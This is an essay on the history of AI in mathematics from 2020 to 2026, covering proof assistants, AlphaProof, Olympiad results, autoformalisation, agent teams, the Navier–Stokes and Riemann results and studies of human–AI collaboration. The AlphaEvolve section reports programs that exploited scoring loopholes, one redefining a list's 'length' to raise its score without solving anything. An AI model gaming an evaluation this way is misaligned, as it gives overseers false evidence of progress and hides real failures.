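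There is firmer evidence for the worry about narrowing, because a shared library has to settle on definitions that fit together. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University told Quanta Magazine that the community running mathlib tries to do its best for everyone and that the process has been largely democratic. She said the community still has to make one decision in the end, even where several would be reasonable, and some people will be unhappy with it. The magazine also reports that Lean suits number theory and algebraic geometry better than graph theory or category theory. It compares this with the influence of Bourbaki, the group of French mathematicians whose abstract style dominated mathematics after the 1930s and left graph theory out of favour for decades. Dick, the historian of the Argonne provers, says she has found many cases where a tool drew attention away from the mathematics and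 towards its own behaviour.

Massot replies that abstraction of this kind forces people to see what makes an argument work and what is only noise. Scholze's experience supports Massot, at least for the sort of mathematics Scholze does. Degenne's remarks in 2023 suggest a less deliberate kind of narrowing. He said that mathlib's contents depended mostly on its contributors' interests, and that each area had only a few people. A field without volunteers was therefore harder to formalise, whatever the reviewers thought of it.

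Riehl would like mathematicians to use several proof assistants, but doubts that this is practical when formalisation takes so much work. That might change if it took less work. In *TauCeti*, a Lean library that builds on mathlib, AI systems write and review the code, while people control the roadmaps for what to formalise next.

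## AI systems that find proofs, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI trained GPT-f, a language model (a program that learns to continue text), to write the steps of formal proofs for a small proof checker called Metamath. Metamath's maintainers added some of GPT-f's proofs to their library because they were shorter than the ones people had written.

A language model produces plausible proof steps, many of which are wrong. Every system built on one therefore needs a way to reject the bad steps, such as a proof checker, another model or a human reader.

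### How AlphaProof learned from Lean

Hubert and colleagues described Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which relies on Lean, in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, 2025). AlphaProof uses reinforcement learning, meaning that it tries things, receives a score and adjusts itself to score better. Its central neural network reads a goal in Lean, proposes tactics and estimates how many more tactics the goal will need.

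Take the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, at the point where the known facts are m = 2 * a and n = 2 * b. A system like AlphaProof would go on as follows:

1. Lean supplies the current goal, ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c.
2. The network proposes several tactics, say "use a + b", "use a * b" and one with a misspelt name.
3. Lean runs all three. It rejects the misspelt one and turns the others into new goals, m + n = 2 * (a + b) and m + n = 2 * (a * b).
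4. The network estimates how far each new goal is from a finished proof, and the search spends most of its effort on the goals that look closest.
5. When no goals remain, the program has a complete proof. It records which tactic worked at each goal and how many steps were left.
6. The network trains on these records, which makes it more likely to propose similar tactics for similar goals.

Lean accepts any legal step, even one that cannot lead to a proof. The tactic "use a * b" is legal, but it leads to a goal that is false when a and b are both 1. The network has to learn from experience which legal steps tend to lead to a proof. Ashby's amplifier needed a test and a manageable search. Here Lean supplies the test, and each proof found makes the next search a little more manageable.

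The network first learned from about 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written for mathlib. It then needed far more problems than anyone had formalised, so DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, often several for the same problem. Many of the translations were wrong, but this hardly mattered for training, because a misstated problem is still a precise statement, and AlphaProof could learn by proving either it or its negation. A mathematician who wants the answer to a particular question needs an accurate translation.

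When a problem was very hard, AlphaProof also generated many variants of it, some of them easier, and trained on those for days before returning to the original.

### The Olympiads of 2024 and 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school pupils six problems, each worth seven points, over two days, with four and a half hours each day. In July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of that year's problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 contestants solved completely. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Neither solved the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem.

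AlphaGeometry divided the work differently, between a language model and a separate program. The language model proposes extra points for the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the program applies the rules of geometry to draw every conclusion it can (Chen and Jiang, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). Much of the ingenuity in school geometry lies in choosing useful extra points. Gelernter's program of 1959 had used its diagram mainly to rule out false leads. The first version of AlphaGeometry learned from more than 100 million computer-generated problems and solved 25 of a set of 30 Olympiad geometry problems.

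At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. This matched the world's best high-school students (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). The models worked in ordinary language, without Lean, and within the contestants' time limit. A model of this type writes a long draft of its reasoning before it answers, and its training rewards drafts that lead to good answers. This reward is easy to calculate when the answer is a number, but a person or another model has to grade a proof.

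A model that reasons in words can use any mathematics in its training data, whether or not mathlib contains it, and nobody has to translate the problem into a formal language first. But its prose is usually fluent and its mistakes are as hard to spot as a person's, so people had to read and mark the 2025 solutions.

### Autoformalisation and the spheres in 24 dimensions

Autoformalisation joins the two approaches. A model finds a proof in words, and the same model or another then translates it into Lean, where the kernel can check it. The translation step became practical at scale in 2025. Kontorovich and Tao had started a project in 2024 to formalise a strong form of the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes there are below a given number, and it was still incomplete after a year and a half. In September 2025 the company Math Inc. announced that its agent Gauss had completed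 the formalisation in three weeks, although experts still had to outline the argument for it.

Early in 2026 Gauss formalised two theorems about packing equal spheres as densely as possible. Maryna Viazovska had solved the problem for spaces of eight dimensions in 2016. Henry Cohn, Abhinav Kumar, Stephen Miller, Danylo Radchenko and Viazovska then solved it for 24. Their method looks for a function f with a special combination of properties:

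- f equals 1 at the origin, and is zero or negative at every distance of 2 or more.
- The Fourier transform of f, which describes f as a combination of waves, also equals 1 at the origin and is never negative.

Suppose that spheres of radius 1 are centred at the points of a lattice, so that no two centres are closer than 2. The sum of f over the lattice points is at most 1, because f equals 1 at the origin and is never positive at distance 2 or more. The Poisson summation formula shows that this sum also equals the sum of the Fourier transform of f over a related lattice, divided by the volume of space per sphere. The transform equals 1 at the origin and is never negative, so its sum is at least 1, and the volume per sphere must therefore be at least 1. The density is then at most the volume of a single sphere, which in 24 dimensions is π¹²/12!, or about 0.19 per cent. The Leech lattice,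 a very symmetrical arrangement of points, reaches this density exactly. A similar argument covers irregular packings. The hard part is to find f and prove that it has the required properties.

Gauss formalised the 24-dimensional proof in about two weeks, producing more than 200,000 lines of Lean. The published paper is 17 pages long, but it relies on a good deal of earlier mathematics that Gauss also had to formalise. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, the same question in three dimensions, had taken about 20 work-years. That proof involves far more calculation, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates Gauss's speed. People had supplied the theorem and all the ideas behind it, and Gauss automated the kind of work that de Bruijn's students had done by hand.

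### From one model to a team

By 2026 the strongest systems were teams of agents. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, compares them to a research group. A person sets the question and guides the agents, which look for a plan in the published literature, split the problem into lemmas and try to prove them. Several groups of agents can follow different plans at once, while supervising agents compare their progress and drop the plans that aren't working.

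The first famous problem resolved that year was one Paul Erdős posed in 1946: given n points in a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. A finer grid gives more. If neighbouring points are a fifth of a unit apart, a pair is one unit apart when the distance between its points is five grid spacings. Since 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4², each point well inside the grid has 12 such partners, which makes about 6n pairs. Erdős showed that with still finer grids the number of pairs can grow faster than any fixed multiple of n, but only slightly faster. He conjectured that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs is at most n to that power once n is large enough, however the points are arranged.

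In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this, showing that for some fixed exponent above 1 there are arbitrarily large sets that do have more. Most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the disproof was the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous problem.

Another disproof followed in July, this time of the Jacobian conjecture. Some polynomial maps have an inverse that is also polynomial. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) is undone by the one that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²). The conjecture held that a polynomial map has such an inverse whenever a certain determinant, which measures how much the map stretches space, is a nonzero constant. Pagel credits the disproof to Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, and counts it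 among the year's results obtained with AI. Counterexamples of this kind are unusually easy to check, because anyone with a computer algebra system can confirm that the determinant is a nonzero constant and that the map sends two different points to the same point.

### A theorem nobody asked for

In August Anthropic published *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, a paper with its model Claude as the author. The zeros of this function determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis holds that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line, the critical line. Claude proved that at least two-thirds of them do. The previous record was a little over five-twelfths. In the 1970s Hugh Montgomery had shown that at least two-thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning that they do not coincide with other zeros, but his proof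 assumed the Riemann hypothesis. Claude used Montgomery's information about primes without that assumption.

According to Anthropic, the result was an unintended by-product of a request to resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself. As with SAM V, people had chosen one problem and received a theorem about another. Claude offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the argument and how it related to earlier work, while Eric Easley, also at Anthropic, produced a Lean version with Claude. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to being solved. That judgement was reasonable in August but stopped holding about three months later.

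### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000, asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The official description allows four answers. Versions A and B say that the motion always stays smooth if no outside force acts. Versions C and D say that it can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. (A and C are about fluid that fills all of space, and B and D about a pattern that repeats in every direction.)

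It is easy to make a fluid break down with a bad enough force. One can write down any flow u that speeds up without limit and calculate the force that would produce it:

force = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − νΔu.

The terms on the right represent acceleration, the fluid's transport of its own momentum, pressure and viscosity. Normally, if u becomes infinite, so does the force. To meet the prize conditions, the terms must grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

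Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, had made partial progress. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how they stack infinitely many well-behaved solutions in layers, forming a cascade that reaches infinite speed. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force is rough. About a year before the events of September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up this approach with Alpöge, using language models to work through the possibilities. Scientific American reports that on 15 August they used it to prove breakdown for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

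OpenAI began on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that two of the Millennium problems had fallen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what people and agents did:

1. Staff set an internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems. They gave the four versions of Navier–Stokes to separate groups of agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
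2. They also set some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, found a breakdown of the Euler equations with no outside force.
3. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the Euler result.
4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed these on to the others.
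5. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the start, a group of some 10,000 agents had a proof of version C, and also of D.
6. GPT-6 Astra, a released model, translated the proof into Lean and verified it in another 17 hours.

In the solution, a vortex spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin strand, speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. The agents working on Navier–Stokes exchanged 2.7 million messages. Executives told reporters that the cost was "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison, a software developer, calculated that the text the agents produced on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes accounted for a little under half of that text.

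### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster and Alpöge released their Euler result just before midnight on 7 September, and OpenAI announced its proof the next morning. Buckmaster had been using OpenAI's tools for his work. He said the company had turned to the problem after hearing about his progress, and had reached its proof by a route almost nobody else was pursuing, breakdown under a smooth force. Quanta Magazine took his statement to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to the pair's unpublished work. Buckmaster said he did not know whether they had used it and was not accusing anyone.

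OpenAI confirmed that the rumour had prompted its effort but denied the rest. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that nobody looked up user data to solve the problem. It said anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. In a later *Live Science* article, the company said that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced the model. It recognised the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force, and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

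The agents could plausibly have arrived at the method innocently. Separate groups had instructions to prove versions C and D, which allow a force, and they could read stored web pages, which may well have included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published papers. This makes OpenAI's denial credible but does not prove it, since outsiders cannot inspect what went into the model. The rumour alone was valuable in any case, because it gave a company with a great deal of computing power reason to think that a problem open for some 90 years might now be within reach. Axios concluded that researchers now have to ask whether they can safely use these companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

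Buckmaster credited the basic idea behind his work to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and thought Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two of them the heroes of the story.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. They used AI heavily, and a computer can check the proof.

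### The October results

On 6 October OpenAI released its 722 papers, which address 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) worked out in *On mass-produced math* how it had obtained them. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and reported success on roughly one in eleven. It described 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. An average result used about three hours of the computing available to a ChatGPT Pro subscriber, perhaps $100 to $1,000 worth, rather than the thousands of agents used in September. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

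One of the papers, which took much more work than the others, proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Under the hypothesis, all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part ½, and the paper proves that none has real part above 7/8. The closer the zeros are to the line with real part ½, the less the number of primes below x can differ from the standard estimate. Leaving out slower-growing factors, the October result limits the difference to x^(7/8), while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to √x. For x = 10¹⁶ these bounds are 100 trillion and 100 million. There are about 279 trillion primes below 10¹⁶, so the October bound is nearly useless there. The result was still a remarkable advance, because until then nobody could exclude zeros from a strip of any fixed width.

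Another of the papers proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other papers from the same release, so a reader has to check all three to verify the result.

On 5 October Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and computer scientists had assumed that no method could improve on the exponent 2. They had made a similar assumption, with the exponent 3, about finding the shortest route between every pair of places in a network. From these assumptions they had deduced that many other problems must be hard too. The new algorithms have exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers,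 the first would save only about 1 per cent of the steps, ignoring any overhead. The result matters because it disproves the assumptions, so the deductions made from them no longer hold. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and she and Alman simplified and strengthened it.

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, gives the best possible limit on a wave's average concentration over a period of time. A wave can concentrate at a point for an instant, as light does behind a lens, but it cannot stay concentrated there. OpenAI's models found a proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day, according to the company's article *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every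 dimension. Human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions the year before.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November in a four-page note; the full argument was only in Lean. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the note at length. Its timeline begins on 6 October, with an OpenAI announcement about a method of the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, and ends on 16 November.

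Stepanov's method proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis about the number of solutions of an equation in a finite number system. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, as x = 3 counts twice in (x − 3)². If every zero counts ten times, there are at most ten different ones. Building a polynomial of low degree that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution of the equation therefore proves that there are few solutions. The obstacle for ordinary whole numbers is that mathematicians normally detect multiplicity by differentiating, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

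According to Alpöge's note, he planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. To imitate multiplicity, Claude then proposed a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn a highly symmetrical function into one with a different group of symmetries. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links. Alpöge wrote that near the finish "Claude far outpaced me".

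This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that made the model. The announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, though Alpöge denied that this explained the timing. But the account is specific, and an author who wanted credit for himself would be unlikely to write it that way.

The proof's size made it a severe test of the checking methods. Its archive contains 175,187 files and no comments. The statement was easier to trust because people had written it well before there was a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how David Loeffler and Michael Stoll added the theory of the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. Volunteers put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Two of the checkers that then accepted the proof have themselves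 been formally proved unable to accept a false theorem if standard set theory is sound. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran these checks on an exported copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It has about 76,000 lines, less than half of one per cent of the original 17 million, so most of the original was evidently not needed for the argument. Rubinstein reported the next day that this short edition had passed every check. It is shorter than Gauss's proof about spheres in 24 dimensions, although line counts depend a great deal on coding style. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines.

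A human proof may also exist. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a draft of more than 900 pages, written without AI. Mowshowitz notes that, by Masullo's own account, the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. Mathematicians were still working through it in late November.

### How many problems have fallen

In early December djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Pagel counted 13 solutions announced in 2026 to problems on Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems, all with AI. The average for the previous decade was about three a year, none with AI.

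Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, and Leech and colleagues found 21 per cent in the October release. These figures do not support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a program can find by chance. But both lists consist of famous problems, which companies have most reason to attack, so they do not show how the same systems do on the thousands of questions that interest only a few specialists. On OpenAI's 4,000 problems, themselves a selected set, the model fully solved about 6 per cent.

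### Who did what

The table applies the four questions to eight of the year's results. A question mark means that the accounts named above do not settle the answer.

| Result | Who chose the problem | Who supplied the ideas | What checked the proof | Who can explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions, formalised | People, long before | Cohn, Kumar, Miller, Radchenko and Viazovska | Lean | The five authors and other specialists |
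| Unit distances, May | Erdős | An OpenAI model | ? | ? |
| Two-thirds of the zeta zeros, August | Nobody; it came from a request for something harder | Claude, using Montgomery's work | Two Anthropic mathematicians, and Lean | At least those two |
| Navier–Stokes with a force, September | The Clay Institute; OpenAI took it up after a rumour | OpenAI's agents, with staff steering them; Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa before them | Lean | ? |
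| 3SUM and shortest paths, October | ? | An Anthropic model, then Alman and Vassilevska Williams | The two authors | The two authors |
| Local smoothing, October | Sogge | OpenAI's models | Lean | ? |
| Navier–Stokes without a force, November | Buckmaster and Alpöge | The two of them and AI models, in unknown shares | A computer-checkable version | ? |
| Riemann hypothesis, November | Riemann; Alpöge took it up | Alpöge for the plan, Claude for much of the rest | Lean and several independent checkers | Nobody from end to end in late November |

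People posed almost all of these problems, but companies now decide which ones to spend millions of dollars on. In October OpenAI entered a whole list of 4,000 problems, which is also a different sort of choice from a mathematician's decision to spend five years on one.

The column about ideas depends on what the companies publish. OpenAI released its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October proofs. Outsiders cannot tell how much people contributed to the rest. Even with a full record, credit would be hard to divide, since staff used a third program to prepare a digest of other agents' ideas for the agents that proved breakdown for Navier–Stokes.

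Formal checking has mostly replaced the referee (fourth column), and human understanding of the proofs has suffered as a result (last column). Buckmaster wrote that the first Euler proof Alpöge sent him, which a language model had produced, was "the most horrendous I have ever read". Lean accepted it a week after the discovery, and the two spent the following weeks trying to understand it and write it up. The Riemann proof is an extreme case. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the argument and decided against publishing a prose version that ran past 250,000 pages.

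The 3SUM paper was written in the older way. Two experts in the subject worked through a machine's proof, simplified it and got a better result from it, and other specialists can read what they wrote. That work has only begun for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein's unfinished guide reduces the whole argument to one inequality about a weighted sum over powers of primes. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

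## What the human contributes when mathematicians work with AI, 2021 to 2026

While some researchers built AI systems to find whole proofs, others built systems to work with a mathematician. An influential early method came from Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, a paper in *Nature*. It uses a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to help a mathematician decide what to conjecture:

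1. The mathematician suspects that one property of an object depends on certain others, and a program calculates all of them for a great many examples.
2. The network learns to predict the first property from the others. If it does much better than chance, there is probably a real connection.
3. Standard techniques show which inputs the predictions depend on most.
4. The mathematician studies those inputs, guesses a formula, tests it and tries to prove it, often going back to an earlier step.

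### A pattern in knots

One of the paper's two examples concerned knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Every knot has a whole number called its signature, which comes from algebra. Most knots also have geometric measurements, such as volume and lengths, because the space around them has a natural curved shape. The mathematicians hoped to connect the signature to these measurements.

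The computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed their work step by step in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021). The mathematicians chose about a dozen geometric quantities and calculated them, with the signature, for 2.7 million knots. The network predicted the signature correctly 78 per cent of the time, and almost all of its success came from three numbers, a length λ and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ. The mathematicians saw that a natural way to combine these was to take the real part of λ/μ, which they named the slope. A plot then showed that the signature is roughly half the slope. If λ = 8 and μ = 1 + i, for example, then λ/μ = 4 − 4i, so the slope is 4 and the signature should be about 2.

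They first conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature is at most a constant times the volume, plus another constant. Then they thought of a family of knots that might break this rule, generated about 36,000 of them and found counterexamples. The theorem they finally proved is

|2 × signature − slope| < c × volume / r³,

where c is a constant and r measures how narrow the space becomes at its tightest point.

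Davis counted eleven steps in this work and found that machine learning mattered in only two, the prediction and the choice of three numbers. The relation is so simple that ordinary statistics would probably have found it. Davis added that everyone involved had a reason to play up the AI, because it had made the results famous. The criticism seems right, but it is mainly about the choice of tool. People still picked the dozen candidates, which a program then narrowed to three.

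The network did more in the paper's other example. A pair of elements from a symmetric group, which consists of the ways to rearrange a set of objects, has both a graph and a short polynomial. An old conjecture says that the graph determines the polynomial, but some of the graphs had 362,880 points, and it is hard to develop intuition about a graph that size. The network predicted the polynomial's coefficients from the whole graph with 63 to 98 per cent accuracy. When the mathematicians gave it only a part of the graph that earlier work had suggested, accuracy rose to between 95.6 and 99 per cent. Its predictions also depended heavily on certain edges that they had not expected to matter. They used these clues to prove that a simple formula gives the polynomial for at least one way of dividing up the graph. If the formula works for every such division, as they conjecture, the old conjecture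 is true.

Davis found this result impressive, but rejected the claim that the network guided anyone's intuition. The network marked many possible conjectures as false and a few as worth studying. This is very close to the role Licklider gave computers in 1960, which was to test hypotheses that people propose. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) argues, more generously, that such networks help most with the intuitive parts of the work, such as spotting patterns and guessing where counterexamples might lie.

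### AlphaEvolve and the problem of saying what you want

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for mathematical objects by writing programs. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which is code that scores each candidate. Language models propose changes to the program, and AlphaEvolve builds on the highest-scoring results, sometimes for days.

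Chen and Jiang report that AlphaEvolve matched the best known method for 38 of 54 sizes of matrix multiplication and beat it for 14. One of its methods multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the standard method and 49 for Volker Strassen's 1969 method applied twice. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In some cases it turned answers for particular numbers into a formula for all numbers.

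This sounds like Ashby's amplifier, except that in practice people put most of their effort into stating the condition a solution had to meet. For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) gave 11 academic mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months, during which the mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments. They also published several papers.

One mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional counterparts of planes) as possible. AlphaEvolve easily found the obvious answer and then stalled, because a score that only counts hyperplanes doesn't show when an attempt is nearly right. The mathematician asked whether the score could give partial credit, and the DeepMind team suggested ranking five hyperplanes that cut almost every edge above six that each cut a sixth of the edges. The mathematician warned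 that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case", so the team proposed a heavy penalty for missed edges.

Programs also cheated by exploiting loopholes in how they were scored. One created its own kind of list and changed what the list's "length" meant, which raised its score without solving anything. A mathematician said that AlphaEvolve was often cheating when it seemed to be doing well. Users therefore ran a short experiment, checked the results, closed the loophole and started again. In doing so they often worked out what they had meant to ask, much as Licklider had in mind when he wrote about problems that people cannot state without a computer's help.

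DeepMind staff ran this study of their own product and helped the participants throughout, with no comparison group working without AlphaEvolve. The study is good evidence of what the mathematicians had to do but weak evidence of how much they gained.

### Systems built around a person's choices

Other designers have tried to make steering easier. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MathCoPilot*, complain that most AI provers return a finished proof that is hard to read and give the mathematician no way to intervene. A proof in their system goes through these stages:

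1. The user states a theorem, and an agent suggests several strategies in ordinary language. The user edits, merges or discards them and picks one.
2. Another agent turns the chosen strategy into a blueprint, which the user can open at any step and change.
3. The user can hand any step to a prover. If a step is too hard, the user can repeat the whole process for that step alone.
4. Other agents translate the finished steps into Lean and write up the complete proof in words.

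The designers left the choice of strategy to the user because they think it depends most on mathematical taste. They tested the system on 12 undergraduate-level problems that GPT-5.4 had failed to solve. The system solved nine at the first attempt and a tenth after breaking the difficult part into smaller steps.

The tenth problem asked for a proof that a certain integral behaves like −0.10e^(3.98x)/x as x grows. But 3.98 is rounded from about 3.9807, so by x = 10,000 the formula is wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. The system proved the exact formula and, separately, that the rounded numbers are close to the exact ones. These results do not measure how much a person adds, because GPT-5.4 alone had no similar chance to refine its proofs, and the designers left experiments with users for later.

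In *AI co-mathematician*, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) describe a system in which the person makes the main decision at the start. In their example, a mathematician wants upper bounds for variants of the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest shape that can get round a corner. A coordinating agent asks which of two open variants to work on and whether any new bound would be enough. The main work begins only after the mathematician approves a list of goals. Agents then pursue the goals in parallel, and margin notes in a shared draft mark the passages where the reviewing agents got stuck.

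Kontorovich wanted a person involved to speed up the work. His plan for "quasi-autoformalisation" has four agents. A Decomposer splits a textbook argument into small steps, a Translator states each step in Lean, a Solver tries to prove them, and a Conductor decides how to handle failures. The mathematician can step in as a "super-Conductor" whenever a quick hint would save a long search. Kontorovich insisted on Lean because small errors accumulate. A system with a 99 per cent chance of getting each step right has about a 0.004 per cent chance of getting 1,000 steps right.

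He tried the scheme on the proof that √2 is irrational, with Claude as Decomposer and Translator and some help of his own. The result took 140 lines, although one would have been enough because mathlib already had the theorem. When Gauss formalised the prime number theorem in September 2025, a mathematician acted as Decomposer. Kontorovich suspected this job might be automated too. Within about a year, Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem was producing more than a million lines a day, much too fast for a person to prepare the steps.

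### A proof in six parts

*AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* records in unusual detail who did what in one proof. The proof concerns an elastic material full of tiny, evenly spaced pockets of incompressible fluid. As the spacing ε shrinks, the material behaves more and more like a uniform one. The proof shows that the error in treating it as uniform is at most a constant times √ε, so making the spacing a hundred times smaller makes the bound ten times smaller.

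The researchers' system, AIM, had failed to prove this alone. They split the problem into six parts and tried to help as little as possible.

| Part of the proof | Difficulty, as the researchers rated it | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Expand the equations at the large and small scales | Easy | The researchers, by hand |
| Derive the equation for the uniform material | Medium | The researchers, by hand |
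| Show that this equation has exactly one solution | Hard | AIM found the right theorem, and the researchers fixed the details |
| Check a standard technical condition (ellipticity) | Medium | AIM, almost completely |
| Bound the error | Hard | AIM found the approach, and the researchers corrected and completed it |
| Show that the solution within one cell is smooth enough | Hard | AIM, after hints |

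The last part began as a gap in AIM's argument about the error, which assumed the smoothness property without proving it. The expert thought the property was probably true and asked for a proof, which AIM could not give. The expert then supplied definitions from three areas of theory without knowing whether any would help, and AIM eventually found a proof using one of the three, Schauder theory.

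The researchers describe five ways of working with AIM. They gave it a specific theorem, idea or correction; supplied a whole theory as a set of definitions and lemmas; went through rounds of criticism and revision; kept some tasks for themselves; and used simpler tricks, such as running a problem several times or telling AIM the expected conclusion.

Here people did the easy algebra, because AIM kept making mistakes in it, and AIM did much of the hard analysis. Bush and Licklider would have expected the machine to do the routine algebra and a person to find the right theory. The difference may reflect the models of 2025 more than machines in general, and a computer algebra system might have handled the expansion.

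*Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025) describes a simpler exchange between a statistician and GPT-5. The author pasted a theorem and its proof into the model and asked for a better upper bound. The model built on the author's reasoning to sharpen both the upper and lower bounds, and the author checked the results and explained any mistakes to it. Each answer took up to 25 minutes.

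### What people do when they can choose

Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, first surveyed people in late 2025 about what they wanted from AI. They received 31 usable responses, mostly from people reached through mailing lists and social media. Of the 27 who gave a clear answer about AI's role, 18 wanted to keep control of the overall strategy or the creative work, and four never wanted to use AI. Nineteen wanted to automate central parts of formalisation, but only 11 mentioned using AI to discover proofs.

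The team had already run an experiment that summer. Seven people, ranging from Lean beginners to experts, each received six theorems with ordinary proofs and had to formalise the statements and proofs. They worked on three for a week without AI and three for a week with any tools they liked, in random order, and recorded their screens. Experienced Lean users then marked each attempt right or wrong.

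Access to AI raised the chance of a correct formalisation by about 30 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 10 to 50. It had no clear effect on the time people took. Five of the seven did most of the formalising themselves and used AI to complete lines or find lemmas. One, who had little experience of Lean, left nearly everything to AI and got only one problem right. The seventh used one tool to suggest lemmas, another for repetitive code and a third to rewrite code in a different style.

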